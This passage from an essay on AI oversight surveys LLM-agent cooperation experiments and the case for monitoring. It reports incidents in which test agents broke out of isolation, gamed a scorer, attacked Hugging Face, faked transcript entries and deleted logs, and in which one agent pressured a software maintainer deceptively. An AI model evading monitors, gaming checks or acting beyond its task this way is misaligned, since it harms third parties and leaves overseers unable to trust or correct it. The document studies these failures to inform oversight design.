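Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested similar arrangements in a market that some agents set out to exploit. Eighteen copies of the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent spent 1 point to produce each unit and gained 3 points for each unit of a needed good it consumed. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one of each needed good gained 4 points a round. If both partners took its goods and delivered nothing, it lost 2 points.

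Over 200 rounds, the researchers raised the number of hostile agents, which they call trolls, from zero to 16. They compared a market where agents could only talk with seven others that each added a mechanism, such as reputation scores, binding contracts, costly sanctions or the power to cut ties with cheaters. The market with mediation did best. Its traders voted on the mediator's rules, and the mediator could then complete a swap for both sides or cancel it.

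The researchers next tried to defeat mediation with trolls that ran on language models, revising the trolls' prompts through six versions. The strongest attack reduced the honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 percent, but the market kept working.

This is one of the few results that measure what happens to honest agents in a mixed population. It shows that a mediator can limit their losses, which is part of the guarantee role. But the honest agents were not designed to be willing cooperators. They were instructed to maximise their own payoff and told that they had no obligation to cooperate, so they presumably traded honestly because it increased their payoff.

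How much protection a mechanism gives can also depend on its details. In the market with reputation scores, each trader started at 1, and every new trade counted for a tenth of its score. A trader with a perfect record could cheat six times in a row before its score fell close to 0.5. Honest traders could therefore keep trusting a partner that had already started to exploit others.

Another of the mechanisms was an adaptation of a system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) proposed to stop language models from colluding in markets. According to Ng and Shen, one program monitors the market for suspicious signals and another imposes escalating penalties. These penalties have a different purpose, which is to protect customers and honest competitors by changing the motives of sellers who keep prices high together. Those sellers may trust each other completely, and a rule against collusion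 gives them little reason to stop if breaking it is profitable and carries no penalty. In Ng and Shen's market, where the danger was cheating rather than collusion, the adapted system did less well than mediation.

### When agents do the punishing

In the experiments so far, a program usually did the enforcing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) left enforcement to the agents. They repeated Gürerk's experiment with sets of seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from another member or to give that member 1 token.

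Models that reason at length before answering cooperated less than ordinary ones. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as the people in Gürerk's experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. In 69 percent of cases, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer, which none of the ordinary models did. It also chose the group with sanctions 28 percent of the time, while Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose it.

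These ordinary models hardly ever punished anyone in the group that allowed sanctions. People in Gürerk's experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but GPT-4o's ratio of punishments to rewards rounded to 0.00. The threat of punishment may have been enough, like Rawls's penalty that never needs to be imposed, or the models may have tended to contribute and would have done so without sanctions. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right, because the agents chose their own groups.

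When models did punish, the losses could exceed the gains from contributing. An agent in this game has 40 tokens a round if nobody contributes or punishes, and each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have left each agent with about 47.5. The agents ended up with 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment accounts for the missing 10 tokens or so.

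These models are now old, and the difference between reasoning and ordinary models may not hold for newer ones. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models, which defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned first.

Teo also added a punishment stage to his public goods game, using small Qwen 2.5 models. In the human experiments he used for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3 to 15. Among the models, punishment lowered contributions at every model size, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

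Poorly aimed punishment may be part of the reason. Over all ten rounds, models of three of the six sizes tended to punish higher contributors. Revenge doesn't seem to explain this, since being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing in the next. But Teo calls the pattern unstable, because it changed direction between model sizes and shifted a good deal with the wording of the prompt. The largest model punished low contributors, but its contributions didn't rise either. Changing the word "punishment" to "fee" or "deduction" had no consistent effect on contributions.

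Teo also asked some of the models how much they would contribute for different contributions by the others, as Fischbacher and colleagues had asked their students. The largest model said it would give 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, which is similar to human conditional cooperators. So at least one model responded in the way a guarantee relies on, but the punishment stage didn't trigger this response. That would have required the model to expect the others to give more because they might be punished. Its contributions generally changed little from round to round, which suggests that it didn't revise its expectations much.

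The finding is a reason not to assume that sanctions that work for people will also work for AI agents. It is weak evidence about current systems because it comes from one researcher's working draft about small, older models. His software also recorded some unreadable answers as decisions not to punish.

### The experiment that is still missing

Most of these studies set the agents' motives with a prompt, so they partly measure how well a model follows instructions. A model told to maximise the group's payoff can read the payoff table and pick the outcome with the largest total. Prosocial agents did so nearly every time, which shows that they understood the task but is little evidence of how a model with similar values of its own would act under pressure. The selfish agents were likewise models instructed to be selfish. The games also had clear payoffs, few players and little at stake, and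 in many of them the agents were all copies of one model with the same instructions.

One small experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. They gave Grok 4.1 Fast a fixed agreement and changed only whether they told it the agreement would be enforced. In one-off games, the model broke the agreement 4 percent of the time when told it would be enforced and 27 percent of the time otherwise. At the lake, where all the agents were selfish and the cap was 3 tons each, the figures were 51 and 85 percent.

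This model therefore behaved differently when it believed the agreement would be enforced, even though the agreement itself stayed the same. But the promised enforcement applied to everybody, so the experiment can't separate enforcement's role as a motive for the model to cooperate from its role as a guarantee that others will. Fehr and Gächter's experiments on people have the same limitation.

Shinada and Yamagishi's design could separate them, because it varied who was liable to punishment. None of the AI studies described here did this. A version for AI agents would need four conditions:

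| Who may be penalised | What more cooperation than in the first condition would show |
|---|---|
| Nobody | This is the baseline |
| Only the agent itself | Enforcement gives the agent a motive |
| Only the other agents | Enforcement against others reassures the agent |
| Everyone | The two effects together |

The experimenter could create these conditions by changing a sentence in the prompt. The agents should have no instructions about whose payoff to maximise, and they should know that some of the others may be opportunists, since otherwise they may not need a guarantee. Asking each agent what it expects the others to do would show whether enforcement changed its expectations. Testing penalties both smaller and larger than the gain from defecting would also be useful, because the evidence on people suggests that only the larger ones may reassure those who are exempt.

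The experimenter could keep the prompts truthful by actually exempting some agents and penalising others. Agents that suspected a test might still cooperate in all four conditions, which would hide any effect. Even a clear result would apply only to the models and games in the experiment.

The condition in which only the other agents can be sanctioned would matter most for deciding how to treat AI agents that seem trustworthy. It would help show whether an operator could exempt these agents from sanctions and still reassure them by enforcing the rules against everyone else.

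## What monitoring can guarantee when some AI systems have other motives

Until someone runs that experiment, companies have to decide which AI agents to monitor without knowing how much the agents respond to reassurance. But people also lose out when an agent breaks a rule, so the case for monitoring doesn't depend only on the agents.

### The argument for AI systems

Hobbes, Hart and Rawls wrote about people, but a similar argument applies to AI systems:

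1. Some AI systems have motives that would lead them to break a rule when they expected to gain.
2. Nobody can reliably tell which systems these are.
3. Parties that keep the rules therefore lose out, or hold back from dealings that would have benefited everyone.
4. Monitoring with consequences would prevent most of these losses at a tolerable cost.

If all this is true, operators (the companies and people who run AI systems) should monitor every system, including those that would follow the rules without monitoring. They can't exempt those systems without knowing which ones they are. A "motive" here is a result that a system reliably works towards, such as a high score on a test.

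Many of the willing parties are people who use AI systems. Suppose an agent could save a user $20 worth of work, but a bad agent with access to her email would do $1,000 of damage. If she thinks one agent in twenty is bad, she would expect to lose $31 on average by using one, so she does the work herself. If she knows monitoring stops nine in ten bad acts, she can expect to gain about $15 by using an agent.

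Operators have to trust one another in a similar way. Two companies might both benefit if their agents shared a pool of data. But a company that acts through agents keeps its promises only if the agents do, and the other company can't easily check in advance whether they will.

AI agents that keep to their instructions are willing parties too. At the lake, the four restrained agents each ended the year 44 tons short because of the fifth agent's raid. An agent may not mind this loss, but its user will, because the agent can no longer do all the work she gave it.

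### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw didn't provide a way in. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

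OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Most of the 500 agents that did not join the attack probably never faced the choice. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined, so at most 53 of the 500 came from that group. Many of the others had probably stopped running before the attack or found the board too late.

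METR describes one agent that called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This is like conditional cooperation in reverse, since the agent broke a rule partly because others did. No agent alerted a person, and only three to six considered it.

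The incident is strong evidence that some AI systems will break rules when they expect to gain. What these agents wanted is less clear, because many of them helped other agents even though this lowered their own chances of success. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents, so they may have taken requests on the board for instructions. Nearly every agent present took part, so the incident also doesn't fit the picture of a few opportunists among many agents willing to follow the rules.

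The case also shows that monitoring achieves little without timely consequences. OpenAI's systems recorded the agents' actions and reasoning, but this didn't stop the attack. Earlier in July, heavy traffic from agents had caused an outage, and OpenAI had paused some tests and wiped an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July, after many had stopped running for unknown reasons.

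The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI was checking them. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a code improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. Because the agents thought generating a code would not be enough, they looked for ways to fake their transcripts and attacked Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. In Mulder's experiments, too, a sanction could backfire when people had another way to defect.

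### Ten runs out of 122

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while testing models' hacking skills. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, spread over 10 runs. One model, Mythos 5, took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept code. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

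The 10 runs are about 8 percent of the total, but that isn't an estimate of how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to Out-Law, a legal news site, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, so some of the actions may have come from an incomplete rule rather than a bad motive. As Hobbes pointed out, people who are willing to cooperate can still disagree about what a rule requires.

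Monitoring worked better this time, because AISI's general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic and the institute ended the tests. But the agents had been active from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper Willison (2026) quotes, so for up to three days the people they targeted had to rely on their own caution. The maintainer protected his project by rejecting the code. AISI found no evidence of harm.

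The two incidents also give some idea of what monitoring costs. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits to study about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. Reading everything an agent does in that much detail would be too expensive for most everyday work. AISI noticed its incident from network traffic, which is much cheaper to monitor. But monitoring traffic wouldn't reveal an agent that broke rules without producing unusual traffic.

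### What a sanction is to a model

Fines and prison deter people who want to keep their money and freedom, but it is less obvious what an AI system has to lose. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes sanctions that mostly restrict what an agent can do. In one version, an agent that breaks rules gets a warning, then a fine, and finally a suspension. It can regain its freedom to act by behaving well.

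Suspension, like other forms of exclusion, can protect others even when it deters nobody. It deters an agent from a first breach only if the agent gives some weight to what it would lose, such as the chance to finish its task.

The Hugging Face agents seemed to care about their scores, because fear of failing shaped their plans. But some believed they had already failed because they had seen a code they shouldn't have. Other agents recruited them for risky experiments by pointing out that they had nothing left to lose. One agent with a lot of computing budget left hesitated before such an experiment, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. A penalty that takes everything after the first breach can't deter a second, which is a good reason to start with small penalties.

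A penalty may have to fall on the firm or person operating an AI agent rather than on the agent itself. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes supporting this with records of what agents did and which models they ran on. The penalty can then deter the operator as penalties usually do, and give it a reason to monitor its own agents.

Developers can also respond to a breach by retraining the model. Pierucci and colleagues suggest training new models on the behaviour of agents that have worked under well-designed rules. This has no close equivalent in Hobbes, whose sovereign can frighten a dishonest subject but can't make him honest. The training reduces the need for later sanctions only if the model's good behaviour carries over to situations where those particular rules don't apply.

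### One hundred copies

If one copy of a model is an opportunist, all the other copies may be too. The table compares 100 copies, which have a single 5 percent chance of all being opportunists, with 100 agents that each have an independent 5 percent chance.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of opportunists | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no opportunists | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 20 opportunists | less than 1 in 10 million | 5% |

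An operator that could survive 20 opportunists would hardly need to worry if each agent's risk were independent, but would face a 1 in 20 chance of disaster if the agents were copies of each other. The average number of opportunists is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much protection people need.

A willing agent that knew the other agents were exact copies of it could infer that they were willing too, so it wouldn't need monitoring to reassure it about them. Users and operators would still need monitoring, because they can't see what motives the copies share.

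Shared motives can make opportunists easier to find. Suppose each opportunist breaks a rule once, and monitors catch one breach in ten. With five unrelated opportunists, the monitors have a 59 percent chance of catching none of them. With 100 copies of one opportunist, that chance is less than 1 in 30,000, and a single proven breach is a reason to stop all of them. This helps only if the breaches are spread out over time, because if all 100 copies act within the same hour, the operator finds out too late to stop them.

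Using several models reduces the danger. If the operator ran ten copies each of ten unrelated models instead of copies of a single model, and each model had a 5 percent risk of being opportunistic, the chance of more than 20 opportunists would fall from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent, but the chance of having at least some would rise from 5 to 40 percent. Törnberg warns that agents that seem independent may share training data and systematic errors, so the benefit could be smaller.

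The two incidents are closer to the case where systems share a motive. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and most of AISI's unsanctioned actions came from one model. But copies don't always act alike, because their circumstances differ, and at least one agent refused to join the attack. A shared motive may also stay hidden until copies face a particular situation, such as an impossible task.

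Monitors can have the same problem. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the attackers were instances of Sol. The researchers found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They had no specific evidence that Sol lied, but couldn't rule this out. Törnberg recommends choosing AI reviewers of scientific papers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The same precaution would make sense for monitors.

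### Agents that can alter the evidence

Hart thought that sanctions work because no person is strong enough to dominate the others for long. That may not hold for a capable AI system. The Hugging Face agents broke out of the containers meant to confine them, and some learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such faked entries. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

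Tampering with the monitors makes a breach harder to detect, so the penalty needed to deter it rises quickly. If a breach gains an agent 1 point, cutting the chance of detection from one in two to one in twenty raises the necessary penalty from 2 points to 20. An operator may have no penalty that large, because the most it can do is stop the agent and withdraw whatever the agent was working for. Larger penalties also give an opportunist more reason to tamper with the monitors.

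Keeping the evidence out of the agents' reach is a better solution, but the guarantee holds only while that evidence stays secure. Some agents deleted logs they could reach, but this didn't affect OpenAI's own transcripts, which came from a separate system. The researchers found no sign that agents had erased earlier entries from those transcripts. By 13 July, however, agents had gained administrator access to the software store that carried their messages, and they later broke into more of OpenAI's systems.

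### Trust among colluders

The agents on the message board had trust problems of their own, and solved some of them in ways that resemble those used in the irrigation systems Ostrom studied. They agreed on who was in charge of each shared file and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. When a file disappeared and the agent in charge of it didn't answer, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file, and the agent in charge later thanked it.

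After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents published keys for this. Agents also pressed one another to keep promises. One agent tried to delay a damaging experiment it had promised to take part in. Another urged it to keep its promise, and the first agent reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead.

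METR noticed no free-riding of the kind that ruins public goods games. That would be good among people sharing a pasture, but these agents were colluding, since they got the benefits while Hugging Face and OpenAI bore the losses. The tools that let agents trust each other made the attack easier to organise.

An operator that reassures agents to get them to cooperate therefore has to consider how they might use that reassurance. Identities and records that only the agents can read could help colluders as much as honest agents, but records that the operator can also read make collusion riskier. An easy way for agents to report problems could also help, because a few agents considered warning someone about the attack and some of them saw no way to do it.

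### Institutions that ignore motives

Pierucci and colleagues argue that if AI agents may pursue goals of their own, safety can't depend on their good intentions. They distinguish a norm, which states what an agent should do, from a rule, which also states what will happen if it doesn't. They regard training and written instructions as norms that an agent may override under pressure. They propose instead a public set of rules outside the agents' own code, with programs that detect violations and impose consequences. Following the rules should then be each agent's best choice, whatever its values.

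Human institutions also rely on guilt, loyalty and reputation. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so their framework relies only on formal consequences. This makes it attractive when nobody can tell which agents would cooperate willingly. It would treat opportunists and willing cooperators alike, and protect the cooperators from the opportunists.

But motives still matter in this framework, because its penalties deter only agents that want to avoid them. If AI models do the monitoring, their motives matter too. Hart similarly said that sanctions depend on people who willingly help to enforce them.

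Pierucci and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to check than agents. Checking every pair among 1,200 agents for harmful interactions would take 719,400 checks, but a set of rules needs checking only once, however many agents it covers. The argument depends on the penalties exceeding the gains from breaking the rules, and those gains can grow with the size of the group. For example, some Hugging Face agents set up automatic messages to tell other agents about the scorer after their own runs had ended, which a lone agent could not have done. Rules that make cheating unprofitable for one agent might therefore fail to do so for a group of 1,000.

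An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows that motive and prevention can both lead to a record with no violations. An agent had a confidential file and could give the work to a specialist in its own organisation or to a better one outside, but the rules prohibited sending the file outside without approval. When nobody mentioned the restriction, agents sent the file outside in 46 of 384 runs. With a detailed written rule, they never tried. With a program that tracked the file's original restriction, there were also no violations, but the program had to block attempts in 51 runs.

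The result casts some doubt on the idea that written norms are too weak to rely on, although the models tested were mostly small or older and the pressure on them was mild. Agents in different conditions also had different information, so the experiment doesn't show that instructions work better than enforcement in general. As with the enforced caps at the lake, an operator would have to look at what the agents attempted to see the difference.

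The enforcement method also mattered. A simpler program checked only the file's current label, which agents could change, and it failed to stop 22 violations, 18 of them by DeepSeek V3.2, one of the four models. Even a completely reliable enforcer can fail to protect anyone if it relies on information that an opportunist can edit.

### Certified good values

Another approach is to build concern for others into AI systems and have an independent body certify it. Good values can help where rules can't, as they did for Huang and colleagues' prosocial agents. One certificate could cover every copy of a model, so users wouldn't have to judge each agent separately.

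A certifier has to rely on the same kinds of test as everyone else, and a model may recognise them. A mistaken certificate would also expose everyone who relied on it to the same hidden risk. Certification doesn't remove the need for monitoring, because someone would still have to check that the agent in use was the certified version.

Good behaviour by each AI system may not be enough to secure cooperation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three AI booking services each try to get tables for their own users. The services reserve tables they may not need, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. People go hungry while tables in supposedly full restaurants stand empty, even though each system does exactly what its designers specified.

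This is a good objection to certifying that an agent serves its user well. It is a weaker objection to certifying that an agent cares about everyone affected, because that agent would take the other diners' losses into account. But even that agent might not know that its bookings were part of the problem. Monitoring the whole system could reveal this, and if the agents then changed their behaviour willingly, no penalty would be needed.

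### Institutions without more punishment

The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* recommends judging sanctions by more than how much cooperation they produce. Sanctions should also be legitimate, proportional, reversible and understandable to the agents. The paper also recommends testing how a group recovers after a breach, since one punishment can set off others.

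Mistaken penalties are a strong reason to make sanctions reversible. Suppose 95 of 100 agents keep a rule and five break it. If monitors catch half of the rule-breakers and wrongly report 5 percent of the honest agents, they will report an average of 2.5 rule-breakers and 4.75 honest agents, so about two-thirds of the penalties will go to agents that did nothing wrong. A temporary restriction with a quick review would limit the damage, while a permanent ban would gradually remove honest agents from the system.

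Abdullah X's results suggest that agents can recover after being blocked. When the program that tracked the original restriction blocked an agent, the agent went on to finish the job legitimately in 44 of 51 runs. When the program that trusted the current label blocked an agent, the agent later broke the rule in 8 of 32 runs. A system that gives second chances still needs sound enforcement, because an agent can use a second chance either to do the work properly or to find a way round the block.

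People also need to be able to challenge the enforcer. Törnberg proposes that AI institutions record the reasons for their decisions and allow independent appeals, but warns that an appeal does little good if the people or systems hearing it share the original bias. According to the poster for the position paper, people should also have a say in the values of such institutions for as long as they bear the consequences. These proposals for research and design are untested, but they address the willing parties' reasonable fear of the enforcer better than heavier penalties would.

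### Why a well-meaning AI might accept oversight

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks the models to accept human oversight even if they have good values, because people can't yet verify that they do. Anthropic is addressing models that would cooperate willingly, so its argument is about what they owe to others who can't tell that they would.

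An AI system may be sure that its values are good and that a particular check is pointless, but a system with bad values might be equally sure. If developers let confident systems skip checks, both will do so. Suppose that 95 percent of systems have good values, that each good system gains 1 point by skipping a pointless check, and that each bad system does 100 points of damage by skipping one. Letting every system decide then loses about 4 points per system on average, and would be worthwhile only if the damage were below 19 points.

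One objection is that the systems most in need of oversight are the least likely to be persuaded by this argument. An opportunist can say that it accepts oversight while looking for a way around it. But willing systems still help to expose opportunists by accepting oversight themselves. Suppose, as before, that 95 percent of systems are willing, and that one opportunist in five tampers with its records. If willing systems never tamper, any system caught tampering is an opportunist. If 5 percent of willing systems also tampered, for what they considered good reasons, only about 17 percent of the tamperers would be opportunists.

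Another objection is that the overseer may be the one with bad values. Locke's warning about lions applies to a company or government that controls many obedient AI systems. But the argument only supports letting others observe and stop a system, not having it do whatever they ask. A system can openly refuse to take part in something harmful without deceiving its overseers or disabling their controls. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an abusive overseer could retrain or replace a system that refuses, so the overseer needs monitoring too.

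The argument also depends on how poorly people can currently verify an AI system's values. If they were sure that only one system in 10,000 was bad, the same calculation would favour letting systems decide unless a bad one did more than 9,999 points of damage. Universal monitoring can make it hard to become that confident, so an operator that wants to eventually relax oversight will have to do so gradually, starting where a mistake would do the least harm.

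### Protecting AI systems from people

The guarantee discussed so far protects people and rule-keeping agents from AI systems with other motives. Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider the opposite danger, that people will harm AI systems that would have cooperated. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people and AI systems are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma under present law. In their view, each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would do great harm to both.

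*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An earlier abstract of the paper says that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would have little effect alone. Economic rights would do more because they would allow people and AI systems to make many small deals that benefit both, giving each side something to lose by attacking the other.

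Suppose that trade is worth 1 point a round to an AI system, that each round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, and that a successful attack is worth 6 points once. Trade is then worth 10 points in total, so the system does better by keeping the peace. If it can't rely on its contracts, it has no trade to lose, and attacking looks better. Attacking also looks better if the system expects people to switch it off soon, because with a 50 percent chance of another round, trade is worth only 2 points.

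This is a guarantee in Hobbes's sense, because it lets an AI system perform its side of a deal without fearing that people will take the benefit and give nothing back. It matters only for systems with interests of their own to protect. A system that only wants to carry out its user's instructions has little use for property, and would gain from these rights only if they helped it carry out those instructions.

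The rights would also have to be credible. People run the courts and could repeal the law, perhaps just when AI systems had become most useful or most frightening. To trust the arrangement, an AI system would need evidence that courts had ruled against people and that people had complied. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether 100 copies of a model own one bank account or 100, and whether all of them are liable for what one of them does.

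Owning property would help AI systems that intend to break their agreements as well as those that intend to keep them. A system planning to break an agreement could first use its earnings to buy computing power or hire people. Treating AI systems more like companies could partly address this, because companies that can own property and sue others also have to keep accounts and submit to audits. An AI system with similar rights could have similar duties, and its records could serve as evidence if it accused a person of breaking a contract.
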